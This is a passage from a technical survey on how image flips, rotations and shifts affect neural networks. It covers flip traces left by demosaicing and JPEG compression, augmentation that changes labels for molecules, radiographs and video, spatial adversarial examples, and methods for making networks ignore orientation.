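Many digital cameras record only one colour at each pixel, in a repeating pattern, and software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels in a step called demosaicing. If green and red alternate along a row, four pixels are green, red, green, red, and the mirrored row starts with red. Five pixels are green, red, green, red, green, which is the same in both directions. Flipping an image before demosaicing therefore gives the same result as flipping it afterwards only if the image has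 an odd width.

JPEG compression typically stores colour at half the resolution, so each 8 × 8 block of colour values covers 16 × 16 pixels. If the image's width isn't a multiple of 16, the incomplete block is always on the right, and a flip moves it to the left. JPEG compression therefore commutes with a flip only if the width is a multiple of 16. Demosaicing commutes with a flip only if the width is odd, so the two steps together never do.

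The researchers tested these predictions on images of random noise, which have no content that could reveal a flip. They used widths of 99, 100 and 112 pixels and applied demosaicing, JPEG compression or both, which gave nine cases. They predicted that flips would be undetectable in two of them, demosaicing alone at 99 pixels and JPEG compression alone at 112. Networks did no better than guessing in those two cases and were almost perfect in the other seven.

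Random cropping changes the prediction, because the pattern no longer begins at a fixed place in the image. Whether a flip can be detected then depends on whether the pattern has a mirror line anywhere. The colour pattern has one through the middle of every pixel column, while the mirror lines of the JPEG grid run between columns. Networks could not detect flips in cropped noise after either step alone. After both steps, the two patterns share no mirror line, and a network detected every flip. Ordinary photographs may therefore carry an invisible trace that survives cropping, although real cameras apply many other steps that this experiment left out.

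### Why a detectable flip need not change the label

A flipped photograph of a guitarist may be easy to recognise as flipped, but the instrument is still a guitar. Whether we can detect a flip depends on how common the image is compared with its mirror image, while the flip's effect on the true label depends on the question being asked about the image. A detectable flip may or may not change the label, and the same is true of an undetectable one.

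| | The label stays the same | The label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Flip often detectable** | a guitarist: "Which instrument is this?" | a chest radiograph: "Is the heart on the usual side?" |
| **Flip hard to detect** | gravel: "What material is this?" | a single hand: "Is this a left or a right hand?" |

Flipping an image can make its label wrong even when a network can't detect the flip. In a collection with equal numbers of left and right hands, for example, a flipped photograph of a left hand looks like a normal photograph of a right hand, so the label "left hand" is no longer correct.

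When a flip does change the label, developers can either leave the image unflipped or change the label with it. Price and Damen stated the condition under which a fixed rule for changing labels works. If two examples v and w have the same label, their flipped versions must also share a label:

$$f(v)=f(w)\ \Rightarrow\ f(Tv)=f(Tw)$$

Left and right hands meet this condition because every flipped left hand is a right hand. Mirror-image molecules meet it for some labels but not others.

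### Mirror-image molecules

Some molecules are chiral, meaning they have two distinct mirror-image forms, called enantiomers. The two forms have the same atoms and bonds but can affect the body differently. For example, one form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists drug efficacy, toxicity and protein binding among the properties that can differ.

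Many networks for such predictions take the positions of the atoms in space as input, so flipping the input means mirroring those positions. Gaiński, Koziarski and colleagues (2023) point out in *ChiENN* that typical graph networks, which represent atoms as points joined by links, cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. Networks that use only distances and bond angles must give both forms the same output, because mirroring a molecule leaves all of these unchanged. If the two forms are equally common and have opposite labels, such a network can be right at most half of the time.

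DimeNet++, a network of this kind, scored 50.0% when Shi and colleagues tested how well it predicted the direction in which molecules rotate polarised light. The molecules were axially chiral, meaning their handedness comes from groups arranged around an axis rather than a single atom. Even several networks that are sensitive to mirroring did no better.

Shi and colleagues gave their own network, ChiDeK, a number whose sign depends on handedness. For an atom at position x₀ with neighbours at x₁ to x₄, in an order fixed by chemical rules, it is

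$$P=\big((x_1-x_0)\times(x_2-x_0)\big)\cdot(x_4-x_3)$$

This is the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix, so rotating the molecule leaves P unchanged and mirroring it reverses the sign. If the central atom is at the origin and its neighbours are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1), the cross product is (0, 0, 1) and P is 2. Mirroring the molecule by moving the first neighbour to (−1, 0, 0) changes P to −2.

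The sign of P determines whether chemists label the atom R or S, the standard names for the two arrangements. Mirroring a molecule swaps the labels, so training on mirrored copies with swapped labels would be correct. The same approach works for a circular dichroism spectrum, which records how differently a molecule absorbs two kinds of circularly polarised light. Mirroring the molecule reverses the sign of each peak but doesn't change its wavelength.

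Toxicity has no such rule. The mirror form of a harmless molecule might be harmless or poisonous, so developers should not create mirrored examples for this task unless someone has measured the mirror form's toxicity.

Naming a molecule's mirror form correctly is also much easier than predicting what that form does. *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations* (2021) therefore treats the R/S test as necessary but not sufficient. ChiDeK scored 99.8% on that test, but 72.8% when it had to rank pairs of mirror forms. It predicted the signs of spectrum peaks with 71.2% accuracy for axially chiral molecules, but only 53.3% for molecules whose handedness comes from a single atom. Shi and colleagues suspect that the data caused the 53.3% score, because the spectra came from slightly different molecular shapes than the ones the networks received.

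### Left and right in medical images

A chest radiograph isn't symmetrical, because the heart normally points to the patient's left. Developers flip such images anyway when they think the side doesn't matter. *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a classifier trained with left-right flips, on the grounds that COVID-19 affects both lungs alike. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), the heaviest of three augmentation settings flips each image with a probability of one half. That setting also adds noise and blur, so comparing the settings can't show what the flips contributed.

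*Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) advises care when flipping images left to right. Most diseases look similar in either lung, but the lungs differ in anatomy, which matters for diseases that affect a specific lobe. Another exception is dextrocardia, in which the heart points to the right. A flipped normal radiograph looks like dextrocardia but keeps its "normal" label, so a network trained to find the condition would learn from a false label.

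Swapping labels doesn't fully solve the problem here. If an image labelled "pneumonia in the left lung" is flipped, the new label "pneumonia in the right lung" is correct, but the heart is on the wrong side. Few real patients look like that, so the network would get correct labels for unusual anatomy, much as the gesture network did with left-handed people. It is safer not to flip when the side matters to the diagnosis. Otherwise, flipping with the original label may be acceptable, but that is for a radiologist to judge.

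A third option is to flip only some of the images, so that they all face the same way. In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), the task was to tell a person's sex from images of the back of the eye. Left and right eyes are approximate mirror images, and the side is irrelevant to that task, so the researchers flipped every right eye to look like a left one. This put each part of the retina in roughly the same place in every image, and the researchers report that accuracy improved. The same step would make it impossible to tell which eye an image shows.

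In radiology, "left" and "right" can be ambiguous, because scans normally show the patient's right side on the left of the picture. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, tested whether vision-language models answer from the picture or from prior knowledge of anatomy. They randomly rotated and flipped slices from abdominal CT scans, then asked questions such as whether the liver was to the right of the stomach. They instructed the models to go by the image, but all four scored about 50% on these yes-or-no questions.

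On the left-right questions, GPT-4o's answers matched the picture 50.6% of the time and standard anatomy 75.7% of the time. When Wolf and colleagues marked the organs with letters and asked about the letters without naming the organs, GPT-4o's accuracy on all the position questions rose above 85%. The model could compare positions, but the organ names seem to have led it to rely on typical anatomy from its training.

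Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones vary widely. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) describes a test where models had to draw a box around a structure such as the left kidney. GPT-5.5 never put the box in the wrong half of the image, while GPT-5.1 and GLM-4V-Plus did so in roughly three quarters of cases. Random guessing would be wrong about half of the time, so their higher rate suggests a systematic mistake, perhaps reading "left" as the left of the picture, although there were only 56 usable answers per model.

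Vision-language models also confuse left and right in everyday photographs. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, gave the same answer for the original and the flipped image on 46% of left-right questions, mostly "left" both times. If the flip reverses the correct answer, one of the two answers must be wrong.

The models tested in the same paper divide an image into patches and number each patch by row and column. The researchers reversed the column numbers in the part of the model that processes the image, but left the pixels unchanged. On 83% to 96% of the questions used for this comparison, depending on the model, the model then gave the same answer as it gives for a flipped image. The models were apparently taking left and right from the column numbers, not from the appearance of the patches.

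### Movements from left to right

*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017) introduced a dataset with separate classes for pushing something from left to right and from right to left. Flipping a clip turns one class into the other, so the new label is always predictable. Developers can either leave these clips unflipped or flip them and swap the labels. *PatchBlender* (2022) takes the first approach, flipping clips of someone throwing something but not clips of someone pulling something from left to right.

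Price and Damen compared the options on a later version of the dataset. The table gives the accuracies for the six classes that swap, the 168 that don't, and all 174.

| Training | Six swapping classes | Other 168 classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 74.4% | 48.3% | 49.5% |
| Flips with the original labels | 41.5% | 49.8% | 49.4% |
| Flips with swapped labels | 73.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

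With the original labels, accuracy on the six classes fell by 33 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. Half of the "left to right" clips now showed movement to the left, so the network could still recognise pushing but had to guess the direction. Guessing would halve the original 74.4% to about 37%, which is not far from the measured accuracy. Price and Damen note that this faulty augmentation was the default in the software they used and in similar networks.

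On the Jester gestures, forbidding the flip for the affected classes worked as well as swapping the labels (95.00% and 95.01% overall accuracy). Swapping can also supply examples of a class that has none. Price and Damen removed all training clips for one class in each of the three pairs in Something-Something and replaced them with flipped clips of its partner. The network then recognised real clips of the missing classes with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 77.3% when it had trained on real ones. On Jester the figures were 67.9% and 90.3%, and the hand-turning gestures again caused confusion.

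A network can label clips correctly without using the direction of movement. Yeh, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *TT-VidT*, flipped clips of pushing, pulling and turning the camera, and checked whether each model's prediction switched to the mirror class. Their own model switched for 81.2% of clips and kept the original class for 0.6%. DisMo, an earlier method for learning about motion, switched for 34.5% and kept the original class for 35.0%. The remaining predictions went to other classes. A model that saw only one frame still switched for 37.1% of clips, presumably because a single frame can show which side a hand is reaching from.

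## How networks fail when the meaning has not changed

A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a coin may mislabel it if we tilt the photograph by 10° or move it a few pixels to the left, although neither changes the true label. A spatial adversarial example is a small rotation or shift chosen to cause such a mistake.

Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with first noticing the problem, in 2015. At the time, most researchers studying adversarial examples changed each pixel's brightness by too little for people to notice. A small rotation looks just as harmless to people, but it can change many pixel values by a large amount, so a test that limits the change per pixel excludes it.

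### Searching for the worst angle and shift

Engstrom and colleagues described each altered image by three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Let T(x; δu, δv, θ) be the image x after this rotation and shift, and let y be its true label. An attacker looks for the three numbers that give the highest loss L, which measures how badly the classifier does on the image:

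$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big)$$

They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width. That is 3 pixels for MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet it is 24 pixels. A 6 is still a 6 at these angles. The researchers compared three attackers:

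- One starts from a random combination of the three numbers and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This direction is the gradient, and computing it requires access to the inside of the network.
- Another works through a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 775 combinations.
- The last tries ten random combinations and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Like the grid search, it only needs to see the network's outputs.

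The table shows how ordinary networks did, as the percentage of test images they classified correctly.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99 | 93 | 76 |
| One random rotation and shift | 94 | 61 | 63 |
| Gradient steps | 80 | 63 | 63 |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73 | 20 | 48 |
| Grid, shifts only | 90 | 66 | 60 |
| Grid, rotations only | 71 | 25 | 45 |
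| Grid, rotations and shifts | 26 | 3 | 31 |

In the grid rows, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets every version of it right. The network did this for 31% of ImageNet images. With one random rotation and shift per image, it got 63% right, which is closer to what someone with an unsteady hand would experience. The grid figure matters when someone can choose the angle, or when a camera takes hundreds of pictures of the same object and even one error is unacceptable.

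Some images are much easier to attack than others. The network classified 48% of ImageNet photographs correctly on all ten tries. If every photograph had the same 63% chance of being classified correctly on each try, that figure would be only about 1%, because 0.63^10 is about 0.01. Engstrom and colleagues found that the network misclassified most images at only a few points of the grid, but misclassified a sizeable minority at 20% of the points or more.

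### Why gradient steps miss the worst cases

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random try. This was surprising because gradient steps are the standard way to find harmful changes to pixel values.

Following the gradient leads to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest. Suppose the loss has a low peak at 4° and a much higher one at −17°, where the classifier fails. A search that starts at 2° climbs to 4° and stops there. When the researchers plotted the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift, they saw many such low peaks. The plots for MNIST had fewer low peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is close to zero and gives no useful direction.

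Attacks on pixel values also have many peaks, but these tend to be about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches. Such an attack can adjust about 268,000 values in a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, compared with three for a rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues think low peaks are such an obstacle for rotations and shifts because there are so few dimensions. The small number of dimensions also makes a grid search feasible, which it would not be for pixel values.

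A developer who tests rotations with gradient steps alone can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, was 86% accurate on rotations and shifts found by gradient steps, but only 59% accurate on those found by a grid search.

### Why robustness to pixel changes does not carry over

In adversarial training, developers train a network on images whose pixel values have been changed slightly, in ways chosen to cause errors. The network can learn to withstand such changes, and one might hope that the training also helps with rotations.

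This training didn't help on MNIST, where the network got 99% of unaltered digits right but only 1% under the full grid search, compared with 26% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the grid search from 3% to 6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93% to 80%.

Adversarial training covers only small changes to each pixel, so it does not expose the network to anything like a shifted image. If a white digit on a black background moves by one pixel, some pixels along its edge change from black to white, which is the largest change possible. When Engstrom and colleagues combined small pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone.

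### What training and voting recover

One remedy is to train on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the images. This worked well for MNIST and fairly well for CIFAR-10, but it barely changed worst-case accuracy on ImageNet. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 76% to 66%. The ImageNet network trained this way was slightly more accurate on randomly altered photographs (69%) than on unaltered ones, perhaps because nearly all of its training images had been rotated or shifted.

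Engstrom and colleagues then used the ten random tries in training. For each training image, they generated ten random versions and trained the network only on the one with the highest loss. Training took about six times as long. On ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered photographs returned to 76%.

They combined this with voting. When the network is in use, the program makes several versions of the input, rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and outputs the label the network gives most often. The table shows the percentage of images the network still classified correctly under the full grid search. The last row gives the better result from two training ranges, 30° and 40°.

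| Training and use | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 | 3 | 31 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 96 | 59 | 33 |
| Worst of ten | 97 | 69 | 53 |
| Worst of ten, with voting | 98 | 82 | 56 |

Voting is less useful without the special training. It raised the ordinary ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy from 31% to 40%, but lowered the ordinary MNIST network's from 26% to 19%. If an attacker has already turned a digit by 30°, voting may turn it by another 15°, and an ordinary network is even less accurate at 45°.

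Even in the best ImageNet result, accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower in the worst case than on unaltered photographs. The true gap may be slightly larger, because a grid search can miss the worst case. Ruling that out requires a proof, called a certificate, which a later section covers.

### How later networks compare

Engstrom and colleagues tested networks from 2017, and image classifiers have changed a lot since then. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers, including several vision transformers, which split an image into square patches and relate them to each other. The team allowed rotations of up to 20°, and shifts and size changes of up to 10% each.

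Their search program, GeoRobust, treats all the allowed combinations as a box. It tests the classifier at the centre, divides the box into thirds along each direction, and keeps dividing the parts that might still contain a worse result. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the networks in per cent.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4 | 10.6 |
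| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4 | 54.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| ViT (16-pixel patches) | 86 | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8 | 56.4 |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6 | 65.6 |

The best network, Large BEiT, still lost 20 percentage points. We can't measure progress by comparing these figures with the earlier ones, because the range of angles is smaller and the changes of size are new. But high accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't guarantee high accuracy in the worst case. Swin was slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 on unaltered photographs but almost 20 points less accurate in the worst case.

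Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust, and that adding layers helps more than widening them. The large versions of BEiT and ViT beat the smaller ones, but ResNet-50 beat Swin with less than a third of the parameters, and ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-50. The networks were pretrained models from a public collection and differ in design as well as size, so the comparison can't show that size is the cause. It does confirm the earlier finding about pixel changes, since an adversarially trained version of Inception v3 scored 30.6% in the worst case, compared with 28.2% for the normal version.

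More recent measurements show smaller losses, but they are averages over fixed angles. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) rotated ImageNet photographs by 15°, 30° and 45° in both directions. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 67.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 83.8% to 75.4% for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. The preprint still has editing notes in its text, so the figures deserve some caution. Part of the loss may also come from missing corners, because they rotated the photographs after cropping them.

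They also looked at which parts of a picture influenced the prediction. After a shift or rotation, the influential parts could move from the object to the background, for example from a motorcycle to the road. In other cases the prediction still depended on the object but the label changed, as when a network classified a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker. Training the networks to rely on the same parts of the picture before and after a transformation raised ResNet-50's accuracy on rotated photographs by only 0.7 points and lowered ConvNeXt-B's by 0.2.

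Vision-language models vary even more. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports a yes-or-no test with images rotated by 10° to 90°. When the correct answer was yes, GPT-5.2 said yes for 97.9% of photographs and 91.6% of sketches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 89.4% and 80.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, said yes for only about 5% of each. All of the models were almost always right when the answer was no, so Qwen3-VL-8B had an overall accuracy of about 52% by saying no to nearly everything. The stronger models may have done worse on sketches because sketches contain little colour or texture, so a model has to rely more on shape.

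### Failures after a shift of one pixel

Networks can also fail after a shift that nobody would notice. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a very slight turn of the camera by cutting a square of 224 × 224 pixels out of a photograph of 256 × 256 pixels, then moving the square by one pixel. This removes one row or column of pixels at one edge, adds a new one at the opposite edge, and shifts the rest. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible in every such square.

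Researchers counted how often at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the label a network gave a photograph. This happened for about 7% of the photographs with DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled images, and for about 15% with OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion images with captions. The figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 14%. With shifts of up to 9 pixels, the figures rose to 16% for DINOv2 and 35% for OpenCLIP. Some of the changes may have been from one wrong label to another, so these are not error rates.

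The paper's summary gives a larger figure, about 40%, for a different measurement. The researchers took the network's internal description of each image and looked for the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same class. For about 40% of the photographs, a one-pixel shift changed which image was most similar. This matters for image search and other programs that use the description. But among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, for example, several may be almost equally similar to the original, so a tiny change can be enough to swap first and second place.

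Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A program scores every smaller square within the image by a fixed rule and gives the network only the square with the highest score. If the same square scores highest before and after the shift, the network receives identical pixels and its output can't change.

To see how often this happens, take an image n pixels wide and squares k pixels wide. The original image and all its one-pixel shifts together contain (n − k + 3)² different squares, and (n − k − 1)² of these occur in every version. If each square is equally likely to have the highest score, the chance that the winner occurs in every version is

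$$\left(\frac{n-k-1}{n-k+3}\right)^2.$$

For n = 224 and k = 140 this is (83/87)², or 91%. In the experiment, DINOv2's label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for almost 99% of the photographs, because the network usually gives the same label even when a different square is selected. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4% because the network receives less of each picture. The guarantee gets weaker for larger shifts, and it covers only shifts by whole pixels.

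### Possible causes

**Cropping and padding.** The lost corners and the black areas that replace them don't seem to explain the failures. Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained networks on these pictures. Under the grid search, accuracy still fell from 92% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet. When they instead filled the gaps with a reflection of the picture, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell to 5%.

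Quarter turns are an even cleaner test because they are exact. *What DINO saw* (2026) ran transformed photographs through DINOv2, then reversed the transformation on the resulting grid of features. A simple classifier used these features to identify the kind of object in each part of the picture. The overlap between its answers and the correct regions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 for upright photographs, 0.46 after a quarter turn and 0.48 after a top-to-bottom flip. Networks therefore fail even without the edges and blurring that can make matters worse.

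One explanation for these failures is that people usually hold the camera level, so networks see few tilted dogs or upside-down cars during training. The large gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from training on rotated copies support this explanation, as does a comparison involving shifted images. Standard ImageNet training uses randomly cropped photographs, in which objects appear at different positions. When Engstrom and colleagues left out the random cropping, accuracy under the worst shift fell from 60% to 45%.

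But a lack of examples can't be the only cause. Training on randomly rotated and shifted ImageNet images hardly improved worst-case accuracy, although training on the hardest of ten random versions of each image did. OpenCLIP's two billion training images presumably included objects at almost every position, yet one-pixel shifts still changed many of the labels it predicted.

Most convolutional networks subsample the image in steps, for example by keeping only every second value. If a row of pixels has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, keeping every second value, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 0. If the row shifts by one pixel, the same step gives 1, 1, 1. Real networks blend neighbouring values before discarding any, so the difference is rarely this extreme, but some of it remains and later layers can amplify it. Vision transformers have a similar weakness because a one-pixel shift moves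 part of the picture across the border of every patch.

Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a network whose designers had changed these steps so that its output stays the same after any cyclic shift. In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. With realistic one-pixel shifts, AFC's label changed for about 3% of the photographs, compared with 10% for the small ConvNeXt network, the type AFC is based on. This suggests that subsampling causes a large part of the failures after small shifts. The remaining failures must involve the new pixels at the edge, since AFC is exactly invariant when no new pixels appear.

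None of this makes a network insensitive to rotation. In the experiment described above, a quarter turn changed DINOv2's features, while a cyclic shift of the photograph hardly affected them. A variant without information about the position of each patch did no better after a quarter turn, with an overlap of 0.44. Apparently the difficulty comes from the rotation of the picture inside each patch as well as from the patches' new positions. The next section describes networks designed to handle rotation.

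### Objects in unusual poses

Changes of pose are harder to handle than image rotations because they can hide parts of the object. Some views hide so much that nobody could recognize the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) gives the example of a painting seen from an angle that conceals its structure. We need to know what people can see in a picture to tell whether a network has failed or the picture is unclear.

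Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and neural networks the same test. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects, such as a guitar and a cannon, without a background, both upright and in unusual poses. The test was to choose between two names for each of the 147 images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 24 human participants saw each image in two rounds. In one round, it appeared for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise. In the other, they could look for as long as they liked, and took two seconds on average.

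| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
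| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people recognised the objects equally well in any pose. The five vision networks, which take only images as input, lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy when the objects were in unusual poses. The artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain this drop, because the same networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were only 10° from their usual pose.

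The choice of images was somewhat unfair to the networks. The researchers had selected almost half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On these, the five networks averaged 54%, hardly better than guessing. This selection widened the gap between networks and people, but there was still a gap on the poses that EfficientNet got right. On those, the five networks averaged 80% and the best reached 82%, while people were nearly perfect.

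The two Gemini models were the exception and did almost as well as people who had no time limit. Ollikka and colleagues can't say why. Gemini may have been trained on more images, or on more objects in unusual poses. Its developer has published little about the training data, which could have included pictures of the 51 computer models of objects, since these were freely available online. Unlike the vision networks, Gemini could also use the two names while processing the picture, but so could GPT-4o and Claude, which did much worse. Gemini's scores show that even in 2024, poor recognition of unusual poses was not a general limit of such systems.

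When people had only 40 milliseconds to see an image, their accuracy on unusual poses fell to about the level of the vision networks, while upright objects were still fairly easy for them. The noise after each image is meant to interrupt further processing in the brain, so people seem to need an additional step to recognise an object in an odd pose. The brain may be collecting more evidence from the image, or passing signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Eye movements can't explain all of the improvement with longer viewing, because much of it appeared within the first 150 milliseconds, before eye movements are likely to play a part. The five vision networks process every image in a fixed number of steps, so they have no equivalent of a longer look.

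The networks tended to fail on the same images as each other, while people in a hurry tended to fail on different ones. All of the networks took a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, but most people got it right even after seeing it for only 40 milliseconds. People in a hurry had more trouble with a jellyfish, which has the outline of a lampshade, while the networks could use the pattern on its surface. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, but they based this on looking through examples and didn't test it separately.

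A study by Abbas and Deny compared rotations in the image plane with changes of pose. Networks trained on rotated images coped well with rotations in the plane but still failed when the object turned in three dimensions. Whatever the axis, the networks did worst when the object was turned 90° from its usual position.

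## Methods that make a network ignore orientation

The simplest of five common methods is to train the network on rotated pictures, which helped Abbas and Deny's networks handle them. The others penalise a network for changing its output when a picture is rotated, average its predictions over several rotated copies, build the symmetry into its layers, or turn each picture to a standard orientation before classifying it. All five require the developer to know which rotations leave the true label unchanged. For example, a network made to ignore half turns of printed digits will confuse 6 with 9.

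### Training on rotated copies

Data augmentation works with any network and adds computation only during training. The label has to stay the same at every angle the developer uses. The method doesn't guarantee that the network will ignore orientation, because the network learns from a limited number of images at a limited number of angles. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, cite earlier work showing that such a network may not ignore orientation in images unlike its training data. They also cite a result showing that if the training data contain every rotated copy of every image, the average output of many networks does ignore orientation, even on unfamiliar images.

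A network trained on most objects at every angle may still do poorly on the remaining objects at angles missing from its training data. Perin and Deny tested this with handwritten digits in eight orientations, 45° apart. They removed the upright images of one digit, for example the 5, from the training data but kept the 5s at the other seven angles and all the other digits at all eight. Three types of network did much worse on upright 5s than on ordinary test images, even after more than 1,000 passes through the training data.

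Accuracy on the missing images rose when the angles were closer together. Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of extremely wide networks, which succeed only if the classes differ clearly and each image closely resembles its neighbours in the orbit. The networks apparently fill small gaps between angles but don't learn rotation as a general rule. Rotating the training images of every class is therefore safer than rotating only some classes and hoping the rest will benefit.

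### Penalising differences between copies

Augmentation trains a network to label each copy correctly, but doesn't compare the outputs for different copies. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a term that does. In one version, training minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big),$$

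where x is a training image with label y, and x′ is a slightly rotated and shifted copy. The first term is the usual classification loss. D measures how much the outputs for the two images differ, and λ sets how much this matters. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for the original and 60% for the copy. Both predictions are right, but D is above zero, so training pushes the two outputs together.

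The copy x′ can be random or, as in Engstrom and colleagues' training, the worst of ten random tries. Yang and colleagues compared both choices against G-ResNet44, a network whose layers are equivariant to quarter turns and flips. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the worst case again comes from a grid search.

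| Network and training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary, random copies | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Ordinary, random copies and penalty | 89.5 | 73.2 | 96.2 | 90.9 |
| Ordinary, worst of ten | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Ordinary, worst of ten and penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
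| Equivariant, standard | 93.4 | 16.9 | 96.1 | 25.1 |
| Equivariant, random copies | 93.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 84.9 |

With random copies, the penalty raised worst-case accuracy by 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 on SVHN. This was enough to beat the equivariant network, though that network remained more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty because the researchers chose λ using worst-case accuracy on the test images, although they found that a wide range of values beat training without a penalty. They left open whether combining the penalty with an equivariant network would do better still.

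The penalty adds computation to each training step because the network must process both x and x′. Searching for a bad copy adds even more. Trying 20 copies instead of 10 took about three times as long and improved the results only slightly.

Like augmentation, the penalty makes stability more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It applies even when x′ has a different true label, so it would push the outputs for a 6 and a 9 together if the range included half turns. Yang and colleagues prove that if the label doesn't change within the range, a network that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss, given unlimited data. House numbers keep their labels when rotated by up to 30°, and accuracy on unaltered SVHN images did rise. Accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the proof because real training data are limited.

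### Averaging predictions over the orbit

Averaging scores over a picture's four orientations can make any existing classifier exactly invariant to quarter turns. Suppose a classifier gives "coin" a score of 0.9 for a picture, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 after one, two and three quarter turns. The average is 0.6. If the picture arrives upside down, the classifier scores the same four images in a different order, giving 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, so the average is still 0.6.

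Averaging a network's predictions over an image's four quarter-turn orientations takes four runs per prediction, or eight with flips, and the label must be the same for every version. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, prove that if this holds and all the versions are equally likely, averaging the model's probabilities never increases its expected log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. But if the model mislabels most versions of a particular picture, the average will probably be wrong too.

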